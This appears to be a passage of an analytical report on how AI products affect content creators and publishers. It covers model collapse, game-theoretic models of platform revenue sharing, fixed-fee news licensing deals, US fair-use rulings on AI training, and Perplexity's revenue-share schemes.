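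Sampling explains much of this. Suppose one post in a hundred describes a rare bug, and each new model learns from 100 posts drawn from the previous model's output. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the bug is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. In that case, the next model never learns about the bug and can't pass it on. Common facts survive far longer than rare ones.

The collapse is much less of a threat if developers keep the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues retained a tenth of it in each round, the deterioration was minor. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided collapse by adding each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024). In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that errors keep growing if new output replaces the old data but stay below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. In the example above,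 the post about the bug would then stay in the collection every time.

Keeping old data prevents forgetting, but it doesn't give a model new information. An archive that ends in 2022, for example, has nothing about a program released in 2026. New human writing may also become less varied if people rely on AI to produce it, a possibility that *Market Design for AI* explores theoretically.

### Which content the loop could reach

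The loop is weak for settled knowledge, such as the syntax of an old programming language. AI developers already have many copies of it, so losing the next explanation would do little harm. The loop is also weak for talk about personal experience, because Reddit's users have mostly kept posting.

New software is a harder case. A model can read the manual and often the source code, and it can run the program to see what happens. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether this makes up for the missing public answers. It probably does for a well-documented open-source library. It is less likely to do so for a cloud service whose source code is private, or for a fault that appears only on certain machines under heavy use, where somebody has to run into the problem and tell others. Stack Overflow is testing a substitute even for these reports. A company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack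 Overflow* (2026) describes an exchange where AI agents share what they have learned and verify one another's solutions.

The loop is most plausible for new events and local reporting. A model can't work out what a judge decided this morning from old text or by running a test. A user might mention the decision in a chat, but the developer couldn't easily check whether it was true. The forum studies don't show how fast this content would shrink, because reporters depend on a wage and forum volunteers don't. If an outlet covering a major national story closes, a developer can usually turn to another. A county court hearing may have only one reporter, and if her paper can no longer pay her, AI products will have no account of it.

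## A model of a platform that shares its AI revenue

A share of AI revenue could help keep that court reporter in work, but her newspaper might accept a share and still end up poorer than if AI products had never used its stories. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) shows how this can happen on a platform whose own AI competes with the people who post there. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a close real example, stock-photo sites. A customer of Shutterstock or Adobe Stock can buy a photographer's picture or ask an AI trained on such pictures to make a new one.

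### How the model works

Each creator decides how good to make her work and whether to let the platform's AI use it. Quality is a single number, x, which covers everything that helps her work compete for an audience, including its quantity and originality. Each improvement in quality costs more than the last.

The AI's quality is α times the total quality of the work that creators share. If they share work with a total quality of 20 and α is 0.5, the AI has a quality of 10. Visitors divide their attention in proportion to quality, so this AI would get a third and the creators two-thirds. Economists call this kind of competition a Tullock contest, and *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024) had already applied it to human and AI creators. Keinan and Ben-Porat add the creators' decision whether to share. The platform passes a fraction ρ of its AI revenue to the creators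 who share, in proportion to the quality each contributes, and keeps the rest.

Take one creator with quality x. Let O be the total quality of everyone else's work, S the part of it that they share, and T the revenue from all visits to the platform. Before costs, she earns

- T × x / (x + O + αS) if she withholds her work
- T × x(1 + αρ) / (x + O + αS + αx) if she shares it.

Sharing adds αρ to the top of the fraction because the platform pays her. It also adds αx to the bottom, because her work makes the AI a stronger competitor for everyone's visitors, including her own. She could share only some of her work, but that never beats the better of sharing all and sharing none. Comparing the two lines, she does better by sharing when

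ρ > x / (x + O + αS).

The right-hand side is the share of attention she gets if she withholds. If she shares, the AI takes extra visits from everything on the platform in proportion to its audience. If she has 5% of the attention, she loses 5% of those visits and receives a fraction ρ of the revenue from all of them. She therefore gains whenever ρ is above 5%, even though others lose the remaining 95%.

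### Why everyone can agree and still lose

Suppose a platform has 20 creators of equal quality and total revenue of 2,000, so each earns 100 before the AI arrives. With α at 0.5 and nobody else sharing, a creator will share if ρ is above 0.05. If all the others share, the threshold drops to about 0.034 because the AI has already taken some of her audience.

If the platform offers 6% of its AI revenue (ρ = 0.06), one creator's earnings are as follows:

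| | Nobody else shares | All 19 others share |
|---|---:|---:|
| She withholds | 100.0 | 67.8 |
| She shares | 100.5 | 68.7 |

Sharing is better for her in both columns, and also when only some of the others share. The same is true of every creator, so all 20 share and each earns 68.7. In general, each earns (1 + αρ)/(1 + α) of what she would have earned if everyone had withheld, which is about 69% here.

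This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had all chosen differently. The first creator to share gains 0.5, but the other 19 lose about 2.4 each, or 46 in total, and nearly all of that goes to the platform. *Market Design for AI* points to a parallel in research on privacy. When people's data are correlated, one person's sale reveals something about the others, so people sell more than is good for them as a group.

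The platform might get everyone to share for even less. At ρ = 0.04 nobody wants to share first, but once more than ten do, the rest are better off sharing too. A platform could start the process by offering a few early partners better terms.

Large creators need a higher percentage before they will share, because they would bear more of the loss themselves. A creator who supplies half of the platform's total quality would need ρ above 0.5 if nobody else shared, and above 0.4 if everyone else did. A low percentage offered to everyone could therefore persuade many small creators to share but no large ones.

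*Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (2026) concludes from the model that "everyone gains from cooperating" under a well-designed revenue share, but the model shows only that everyone can be willing to share. In the example, every creator agrees freely and loses 31% of her revenue. She agrees because sharing is better than her outside option, which the other creators' sharing has already cut from 100 to 67.8.

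In *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025), a firm may even pay an AI developer to use the firm's own data. One example starts with a firm that has every user, worth 1 in total. The developer could buy substitute data from outside experts for 0.32 and take all the users, leaving the firm with nothing. So the firm gives the developer 68% of its data and a fee of 0.068. Buying the rest from experts would then cost the developer as much as it would bring in, so the developer doesn't buy it. The firm keeps 32% of the users and has 0.252 left after the fee. Both sides prefer this to no deal, but the firm has lost about three-quarters of what it had before the developer entered the market.

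In Keinan and Ben-Porat's main model, only human work attracts visitors. For any given set of work, the AI therefore divides the 2,000 without adding to it, and the game between the platform and the creators as a group is zero-sum. At ρ = 0.06, the platform gains the 627 that the creators lose. Only ρ = 1 would bring each creator back to 100, and then the platform would earn nothing from its AI.

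### How the percentage affects quality

The total can change once creators adjust the quality of their work. Several of Keinan and Ben-Porat's theorems concern equilibria, where no creator can gain by changing only her own choices. If the platform gives away all its AI revenue, everyone shares in the only equilibrium, because a creator with competitors never has 100% of the attention. Any percentage above zero is enough for full sharing if the platform has enough creators and their costs follow a standard form and stay within fixed limits. As the number of creators grows, each one's share of attention shrinks and the platform has to pay less for her consent.

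They also prove that, when creators are identical, total quality rises with ρ. A platform that pays creators a larger share therefore has more revenue but keeps a smaller share of it.

The next table shows the size of the effect for identical creators, calculated algebraically from the default settings of Keinan and Ben-Porat's simulations. In those settings, revenue grows with total quality to the power 0.8 and costs grow with quality to the power 1.5. The first three rows are percentages of their levels without AI. The last row compares the platform's AI income with creators' total revenue before the AI.

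| | ρ = 0.06 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quality of creators' work | 58% | 77% | 100% |
| Total revenue from visits | 65% | 81% | 100% |
| Creators' profit | 45% | 68% | 100% |
| Platform's AI income | 20% | 14% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.06, creators respond to lower pay by doing less or worse work, which brings in fewer visitors and lowers their pay again. Their profit falls by 55%. The platform still prefers 0.06 to 0.5, because at 0.5 the extra payments to creators would exceed the revenue from extra visitors. Better work earns more under this scheme, as the third test requires, but the reward for it is weaker than without the AI unless ρ is 1.

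The first test gives an odd result here. In the example with 20 creators, their combined profit falls from 680 to 304 while the platform gains 408, so the two sides together gain 32, all of it because creators spend less on their work. Some of that spending had only moved visitors from one creator to another, so cutting it isn't entirely a loss. But the total leaves out readers, who get much poorer material.

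Keinan and Ben-Porat simulated 150 random groups of creators with different costs. A stronger AI lowered the minimum percentage that would get everyone to share, but raised the percentage that earned the platform the most. With a weak AI (α = 0.5), the two percentages were almost equal.

This makes sense once the AI has most of the audience. At α = 5 and with everyone sharing, the AI takes five-sixths of all visits, so creators depend mainly on what the platform pays them. If the platform paid identical creators only 6%, the quality of their work would fall to 11% of its original level and visits to 17%. The platform's best choice is to pay 44%, which keeps quality at 41% and raises the platform's income by two-thirds compared with paying 6%.

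Yet creators earn only 26% of their original profit when they receive 44% of the revenue from this powerful AI, compared with 45% of that profit when they receive 6% of the revenue from the weak AI. A high revenue share may simply mean that creators have little other income left.

Whether creators share also depends on how the platform divides the money. If it splits the pot equally among everyone who shares, the best creators may withhold even when ρ is 1. In one of Keinan and Ben-Porat's examples, the better of two creators supplies 80% of the shared quality but gets half of the pot. She earns 164 by sharing and 172 by withholding. If the platform pays only the best contributor, the others have no reason to share. Paying in proportion to quality avoids both problems, but the platform must be able to measure quality, which the model assumes it can.

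### If the AI brings in new visitors

The assumption that AI attracts nobody makes mutual gain impossible for a given set of work. A simple extension is to let the AI multiply total revenue by a factor g. With the quality of their work unchanged, creators then come out ahead of where they were without AI only if

g(1 + αρ) > 1 + α.

Suppose the AI increases total revenue by a fifth, so that g is 1.2, and α is still 0.5. Creators gain only if they get more than half of the AI revenue. At ρ = 0.06, total revenue rises from 2,000 to 2,400, but the creators' part falls to 1,648 and the platform takes 752. At ρ = 0.6, the creators get 2,080 and the platform 320, so both are better off. If the AI increased total revenue by more than half, creators would gain even without a payment.

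Keinan and Ben-Porat have their own version, in which visits depend on the combined quality of human and AI work. With the same settings, g is about 1.38 when everyone shares. The 20 creators would then agree to any ρ above about 0.01, but would break even only at about 0.17. The platform would still earn most by paying the minimum, which would leave creators with about 7% less revenue for the same work. So some percentages benefit both sides, but the platform has no reason to choose one of them.

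There is little evidence that AI products enlarge the audience for human work. In *Should News Organizations Share Data with Generative AI?*, Han, Zheng and Rui (2025) found that news sites with OpenAI deals gained visits on balance, which they attribute to links in the answers and greater awareness of the publishers' brands. But they used other sites' traffic to estimate how many visits the partners would have had without the deals, so their results can't show whether the total audience grew. Some of the extra visits may have come from publishers without a deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, the first creators to share do better than those who hold out. Agarwal and Sen found no sign in their experiment that AI Overviews lead people to search more.

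An AI that makes things to order is more likely to attract new customers. In Luo and colleagues' model, a platform sells the work of two creators and also sells AI output that can match each customer's taste exactly. With their illustrative values, 45% of potential customers buy nothing before the platform adds AI. If the platform then shares AI revenue with the creators, total sales revenue rises from 0.15 to 0.56. The platform's revenue more than triples, the better creator's grows about 2.6 times and the weaker creator's about sevenfold, although creators get only 30% of the AI revenue.

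But the weaker creator no longer sells any work of her own and only supplies training data. If the platform paid her nothing for training, it would have to protect her sales so that she didn't leave and take her data. Once it pays her, it can raise the price of human work and steer customers to the AI.

Part of the gain therefore comes from customers. The price of the creators' work rises from 0.275 to 0.625, and customers as a group are worse off than if the platform used the work without paying for it.

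Keinan and Ben-Porat's main model probably describes news summaries better, because a summary often replaces a visit the reader would otherwise have made. Luo and colleagues' model seems to fit custom illustrations better, at least when the buyer would otherwise have gone without one.

### The value of being able to refuse

Both models let creators keep their work out of the AI, though sometimes only by leaving the platform. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, a creator can refuse and still reach her audience on the platform. Many real platforms don't offer that choice. Luo and colleagues note that Reddit and Meta, for example, make training rights a condition of taking part. Even where a choice exists, many content owners doubt that AI developers will respect it, according to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026).

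The right to refuse adds little to the earnings of a creator acting alone. If the platform could use all 20 creators' work without asking or paying, each would earn 66.7. With the right to refuse and an offer of 6%, each earns 68.7. If they could all refuse together, each could go back to earning 100. One creator's refusal lowers the AI's quality only from 10 to 9.5. The drop would be even smaller if other creators had published the same facts, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

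Older material weakens her position further. Suppose the platform has a permanent archive, open to both the AI and visitors, whose total quality equals that of all 20 creators' new work. The first creator to share would then accept anything above 2% instead of 5%. Developers who already hold Stack Overflow's archive are in a similar position when they negotiate over new posts.

The model also has only one platform, so creators can't take their work to a competitor. Rival platforms might bid up the percentage to attract them. When the platform in the model pays to keep quality high, it does so because better work brings more visitors to its own site. But most AI developers don't host the work they use, and their rivals would share the benefits of paying for it, so they may offer less than the platform in the model, even if their AI is powerful.

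## Fixed-fee licences for large publishers

Few AI developers offer publishers a share of revenue. The most common deal is a fixed-fee licence, under which a developer pays a set sum over several years to use a publisher's archive, its current articles or both. News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, signed one of the largest of these deals with OpenAI in 2024, worth about $250 million over five years.

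The contracts themselves are private, so the known terms come from company statements and press reports:

| Deal | Length | Price | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI, 2023 | Two years | Undisclosed | Training on part of AP's text archive |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Five years | About $250 million in total | Grounding, and probably training |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Three years | Up to $50 million a year | Meta's AI products, not specified further |
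| Condé Nast and Meta, 2026 | Several years | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| AP and Anthropic, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Grounding, for live election results |

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, by Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), gives the lengths and prices of the OpenAI deals. When OpenAI announced the News Corp deal, it said it could show the publisher's stories in answers and use them to improve its products, wording broad enough to include training.

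Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, has not announced its deal with Meta. Its former chief executive told staff about it before he left in early November, according to Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Davies writes that Meta's earlier deals with CNN, Fox News and others were meant to bring their content into Llama, Meta's language model, which sounds like training. But she writes that Meta keeps buying content because people ask Muse, its AI assistant, about local news, sports and politics, which is closer to grounding.

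The AP deal let Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, show live results, credited to AP, on the night of the US midterm elections in November 2026. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) presents the deal as a change of policy for a company that had relied on its legal right to use such material for free. AP also has deals with OpenAI and Google, and AP (2026) has announced another with Apple for Siri AI.

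AI developers can pay publishers a fixed fee for grounding instead of paying per question. Davies reports that an executive at People Inc., a magazine publisher, described its contract with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal".

### Who bears the risk

OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was a little over $3.5 billion, so News Corp's $50 million a year was equal to about 1.4% of it. Suppose News Corp could have chosen that percentage instead of the fixed fee. Over five years, in millions of dollars, it would have received:

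| OpenAI's revenue | Fixed fee | Revenue share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halves every year | 250 | 97 |
| Stays level | 250 | 250 |
| Doubles every year | 250 | 1,550 |

With a fixed fee, the developer keeps all the gains from growth and bears all the risk of a slump, whereas the publisher shares in both if it receives a percentage of revenue.

But a developer that expected its revenue to double every year would have offered about 0.23% rather than 1.4%, since that also comes to $250 million if the forecast is right. If revenue stayed level, the publisher would get only $40 million, so a newspaper with wages to pay might reasonably prefer the certain $250 million.

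A fixed fee still leaves the publisher with risk, because its other income depends on how well AI products do. If AI products become very popular, the publisher will lose more visits and advertising income while the fee stays the same. If they disappoint, it keeps its readers and the fee. A percentage of the AI developer's revenue would pay more when AI products are popular, which is when the publisher needs the money, so it works partly as insurance.

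Publishers have still been keen to sign. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of AI licensing deals, argues in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that News Corp's $50 million a year is nearly all profit and may be more than most of its publications earn.

### Whether the fee pays for new work

A publisher doesn't have to spend its profit from a licence on reporting. In the first section's worked example, a payment of 10 kept the publisher in business because it would have lost the payment by closing. A licence for current articles creates the same incentive, since the developer has nothing to pay for once the articles stop. But the owner of a licensed archive can shut the newsroom and still collect the fee. Only the licence for current articles clearly passes the first test, that cooperation should raise the total.

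Fixed fees do worse on the third test, because a publisher earns nothing extra for better work until the contract is renewed. Jia and colleagues found no public evidence that payments under the news licences they discuss rise with usage, retraining or the developer's later revenue. They add that sellers who have been paid in full have no financial stake in keeping the data accurate.

The prospect of renewal is a stronger incentive under a two-year contract than under a five-year one. It is also stronger when the licence covers grounding than when it covers training on an archive. A developer loses access to new stories when a grounding licence lapses, but keeps what its model has already learned from an archive.

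Paying a publisher a percentage of the developer's revenue would barely increase its incentive to do more reporting. If News Corp spent $10 million on extra reporting and this raised OpenAI's revenue by $20 million, a 1.4% share would give News Corp only $280,000 of the increase. To reward the extra work, the developer would have to pay more to the publishers whose material it used most.

### How the law sets the outside option

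A publisher without a deal can block a developer's crawlers, sue, or do neither. Blocking comes too late for content already used to train a model, so the licence fee for that content depends mostly on what would happen in court.

Suppose a novelist sues a developer for 100 and a trial would cost each side 10. If both think she has a 20% chance of winning, a trial is worth 10 to her and would cost the developer 30, so they should settle between those figures. If a ruling in another case then raises her chance to 60%, the range moves to between 50 and 70, although neither the novel nor the model has changed. In both cases, the two sides together gain only the 20 in legal costs that they save by settling.

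Copyright law can also affect the quality of future work. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) models a content owner who first decides how good to make its content, then negotiates a lump sum with an AI developer. Without copyright, the developer can use the content even if the talks fail. Copyright lets the owner withhold it, and an owner who expects this stronger bargaining position invests more in quality. Gans finds that society is better off with copyright than without it. The lump sum rewards quality because the two sides agree on it after the work exists, so a fee set in advance for five years of articles doesn't have the same effect.

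This result applies when the developer knows whose content it needs and can negotiate with the owner. But when a model is trained on much of the web, nobody can say beforehand which works will matter or which owners will be harmed. In that case, Gans finds that free use can be better for society if the content greatly reduces the cost of training and using it does the owners little harm. As a compromise, he proposes that developers be allowed to train on everything, but that owners whose losses pass a set threshold be able to sue for lost profits.

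### The American rulings

In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, several authors sued Anthropic over copies of their books that it had used to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them.

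Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, before legal fees. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so losing at trial could have cost Anthropic between $375 million and $75 billion. That risk helps explain why Anthropic agreed to pay so much even though it had won on the training claims.

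Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained the books, although Mills calls the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. By Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought one copy of each book would owe the authors nothing more. The settlement also covers only past conduct, so it does not license future training.

Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case brought by authors, in the same week. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training was fair use because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence would often win, since a model could flood the market with competing books. Both rulings came from trial courts and don't bind other judges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that they also depended on the evidence in each case.

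The first appeal court to rule on AI training sided with the content owner. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. ROSS's contractors turned thousands of these into training questions and paired each question with passages from the judgments, graded by how well the passages answered it. On 29 September 2026 the court held that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

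ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court gave this little weight because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS could have written its questions from the judgments, which are free to copy, but using the headnotes was quicker. The court said, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

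The decision may not extend to chatbots, because ROSS's system only returned passages from judgments, without writing any text of its own, and was a direct substitute for the service it had copied. Madigan (2026), writing for a copyright owners' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the reasoning to apply to chatbots too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as harmful to fair use. As of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

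Courts have not settled whether lost licence fees count as harm. The trial judge in the ROSS case counted damage to a potential market for training data. Mills reads the appeal decision as ruling out fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging, which goes well beyond the court's own summary of its reasons. If other courts adopt Mills's reading, each licence a developer signs will help the next publisher prove that a market exists, which would give developers a reason not to sign the first one.

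### Lawsuits and blocks as bargaining tools

Publishers often sign with one developer while suing another. CNN has deals with Meta and Google and is suing Perplexity, an AI search company. USA Today's owner has a deal with Meta and is suing OpenAI. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). Kelly expects *The New York Times* to settle with OpenAI too, before OpenAI goes public.

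For content used in grounding, blocking crawlers may help publishers more than suing. 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on a report in the trade magazine *Adweek*, says that before the AP deal some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to bring it to the negotiating table, and that Claude struggled with questions about current events. This doesn't prove that Anthropic signed because of the blocks, but election results are valuable for only a few hours, and Claude could not have learned them from an archive.

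A block is worth more if the law punishes people who get around it. A judge has allowed Reddit to proceed with a claim that Perplexity conspired to bypass access controls and obtain Reddit's posts through other companies. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers made a similar claim about technical protections when they sued Anthropic in October 2026.

### What the known deals have in common

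Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly reported data deals, of which 26 involved news and 16 involved images. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73. Only 16 deals had a published price, and these totalled $677.3 million, less than half of the Bartz settlement.

Six of the 73 mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material. Only one of the six had a public payment figure, which was $2,500. Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to zero.

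That is a fair description of Reddit, which by early 2024 had paid none of its licensing income to the volunteers who wrote the posts. It fits newspapers less well, because their reporters earn salaries and may keep their jobs because of a licence. Jia and colleagues also warn that their list of deals leaves out private ones and leans towards large American and English-language ones. Prices elsewhere can be much lower. Tobitt cites estimates that OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups are worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

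Kelly's list is more recent and has 99 deals. In 2024, the great majority of announced deals included training. By September 2026, 40% to 50% emphasised training, and grounding was catching up. These figures may exaggerate the change, because a deal can include training without emphasising it.

### Will training remain a source of income?

Jonathan Woahn argues that training will never give publishers a steady income. He says an AI company's customers pay to have problems solved, so publishers should charge when an AI product uses their work to solve one. Woahn has a financial interest in this conclusion because he co-founded Cashmere, which helps publishers charge this way.

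The argument is strongest for old material, because a developer that already has a copy of an archive can reuse that copy for later models unless the contract or a court forbids it. If the training is fair use, the developer doesn't need to buy a licence at all.

Kelly doesn't think training is finished. He points out that people record more of the world every year, with everything from phones to cameras in sports arenas. Developers may keep paying for recordings they can't get elsewhere. A publisher that produces new material every day can therefore sell it for training as well as grounding, as long as it keeps publishing.

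Publishers can sometimes charge for use without a new payment from the AI company. Under a partnership between Perplexity and the academic publisher Wiley, universities and companies that already subscribe to Wiley's journals can read them through Perplexity. Wiley keeps its subscription income, and Perplexity gets better material for its answers without reselling the articles. Woahn acknowledges that a researcher may never learn about an important paper outside her institution's subscriptions.

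Other products charge for each use or share advertising revenue. These tie publishers' income more closely to readers' demand, but bring back the risk that a fixed fee removes.

### Whether licences favour the largest companies

The economist Christian Peukert worries that licensing will leave the market to a few large AI developers and publishers. Negotiating a contract, checking compliance and connecting the data all cost money, and a small company can't spread the cost over many users. If a licence is exclusive, rivals can't buy the material. Discounts or early access for a large buyer can have a similar effect.

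There is more evidence that these licences are expensive for start-ups than that they are exclusive. AP has sold licences to four large technology companies and News Corp to two, so neither has given one buyer exclusive use of all its content. A fee of $50 million a year would be about 1.4% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue, but two and a half times the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million.

Publishers face the same problem. Large ones can afford lawyers. Kelly says small ones mostly want people to discover them, and mid-sized ones have neither advantage.

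Free use would not necessarily help small developers. Peukert argues that creators who get nothing for their work will publish less or move it behind paywalls. Large developers can pay for access, while smaller ones have to rely on what remains on the open web. Data also loses value as it ages. In a field experiment he helped run, personalised news recommendations lost their effect on clicks within a day and a half if the system received no new data about what each user had clicked. That was data about readers rather than articles, so we can't infer from it how quickly a news archive loses its value.

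Free use also favours large companies while its legality is uncertain, because they can afford to be sued. Anthropic survived a $1.5 billion settlement. ROSS closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit against it, five years before it lost on appeal.

A clear rule permitting free training would remove that legal risk and probably help small developers in the short run. But they would still have fewer users and less computing power than their rivals, and would suffer most if publishers responded by closing their sites. Peukert prefers a licence set by law and open to every developer on published terms.

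He objects partly to the fixed fee rather than to paying at all. At 1.4% of revenue, the start-up with $20 million would owe $280,000. A large publisher might not think that worth negotiating over, but it could accept if the same terms applied to hundreds of developers without separate talks.

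## Perplexity and ProRata: a set percentage of revenue

Perplexity, an AI search company launched in 2022, is too small a buyer to afford a fee of $50 million a year. Its revenue in 2024 was $34 million, according to The Information. It has instead offered publishers a percentage of its revenue, at first from advertising and later from subscriptions. ProRata, a start-up led by the entrepreneur Bill Gross, offers publishers half of its revenue.

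A publisher's income from a set percentage also depends on the royalty base (the revenue to which the percentage applies) and the allocation rule (the formula that divides the resulting pot among publishers). The AI company usually controls both. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a revenue share as an arrangement in which the AI product divides the money by its own measure of each publisher's contribution.

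### Perplexity's share of advertising

Perplexity started its Publishers' Program in July 2024 with six partners, including *Time*, *Der Spiegel* and the Texas Tribune, Nieman Lab reported. If an ad appeared with an answer that cited a partner's page, the partner received a percentage of the ad's revenue. Two cited pages earned twice the percentage, up to a cap on the total for each question, according to Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers' share of ad revenue*. Two publishing executives put the cap at 25%.

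Suppose the rate is 5% per page and an advertisement earns 4 cents. An answer that cites one partner page pays that partner 0.2 cents. If it cites six partner pages, the rates add up to 30%, which exceeds the cap, so Perplexity reduces them and each page earns about 0.17 cents. Pages from publishers outside the programme earn nothing, so Perplexity keeps more of the money when it cites them instead of partners.

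Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships, would not disclose the payments. In Digiday's *How Perplexity’s new revenue model works*, she said that cheques had gone out but that the advertising revenue was "not a humongous number yet". For *Here are the hurdles to Perplexity’s pitch as the publisher-friendly LLM*, Digiday asked eight participants about the payments. Five declined to answer and two did not reply.

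The advertising revenue that Perplexity shared with publishers then disappeared. TechRound reports that Perplexity had once defended advertising by arguing that subscriptions alone could not support a sustainable scheme for publishers. But it began phasing out advertisements in late 2025 because it worried that they would damage users' trust, according to TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026). A partner with the same percentage and number of citations would now get nothing from advertising.

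### Comet Plus and its uncertain base

By then Perplexity had a second scheme, Comet Plus, which it announced in August 2025. Comet Plus is a $5 monthly subscription tied to Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and the company promised publishers 80% of the fees. It also set aside $42.5 million for early partners, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). Subscribers to its more expensive plans, Pro and Max, get Comet Plus free.

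Publishers earn money when someone using Comet visits their sites, when an answer cites them, and when Comet's AI assistant uses their content to complete a task. Chan would not tell Digiday how much each kind of use counts.

*Perplexity launches AI subscription revenue-share scheme for publishers* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that seven American and French publishers, including *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, joined at the launch in October 2025. Subscribers and their AI assistants can read these publishers' paywalled articles. This helps Comet Plus with the first test, whether cooperation raises the total, because it gives an AI product access to articles it otherwise couldn't use.

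Chan's two interviews leave it unclear what the 80% applies to. According to Axios, Pro and Max help fund the initial pool, but publishers later receive 80% of revenue from Comet Plus. According to Digiday, Perplexity pools the revenue from all three plans and keeps 20% of it.

The second version would be hard to sustain. The Information reported that Perplexity spent at least $57 million on AI models and web services in 2024, so it was already losing money on revenue of $34 million. If it had given publishers 80% of that revenue, it would have had $6.8 million left to pay those bills.

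### What a percentage yields

Perplexity had just under 260,000 paying consumer subscribers at the end of 2024. It has not published a current figure for Comet Plus, so the older number serves here only to show the arithmetic. Suppose that 26,000 people buy Comet Plus for $5 a month and 234,000 have Pro at $20. A publisher with 2% of the use that counts would receive the following amounts a year:

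| Royalty base | Base | Publishers' 80% | One publisher's 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate sales of Comet Plus only | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $25,000 |
| $5 a month from every subscriber | $15.6 million | $12.5 million | $250,000 |
| All subscription fees | $57.7 million | $46.2 million | $924,000 |

The publisher's income varies by a factor of 37 across the rows, although the percentage, the number of subscribers and the use of its articles stay the same. In the middle row, publishers get $4 a month per subscriber, which is 80% of the Comet Plus fee but only 20% of what a Pro subscriber pays and 2% of the $200 a Max subscriber pays.

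The AI company's size matters even more. One per cent of OpenAI's 2024 revenue would have been more than $35 million, nearly three times the pot in the middle row.

For comparison, the publisher Ziff Davis lost 37% of its traffic from Google, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). If a publisher with 270 million Google visits a year lost the same proportion, it would lose 100 million visits. At the advertising rates that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used for Wikipedia, those visits would be worth between $0.9 million and $3.1 million. A payment of $250,000 would replace between 8% and 28% of the loss.

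It is fairer to compare Perplexity's payments with the visits its own answers replace than to expect them to make up for what Google's product does. Perplexity's users asked 460 million questions in December 2024. The middle row's pot comes to $1.04 million a month, or 0.23 cents per question, while a lost visit costs between 0.9 and 3.1 cents at the same advertising rates. The pot therefore covers the loss if Perplexity's answers replace no more than one visit for every 4 questions at the lower cost, or one for every 14 at the higher cost.

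In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced visits to websites by about one for every four searches on which they appeared. If Perplexity's answers have a similar effect, the pot would roughly cover the loss at the lowest value of a visit and about 30% of it at the highest. The calculation is rough because people may ask Perplexity different kinds of questions, and it leaves out any newspaper subscriptions that readers would have bought.

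The shortfall comes from people who use Perplexity without paying. One subscriber's $4 would compensate publishers for at least 129 lost visits a month, which is probably more than most people would have made. But many users have no subscription, and they can use Perplexity instead of visiting publishers' sites without adding to the money shared with publishers.

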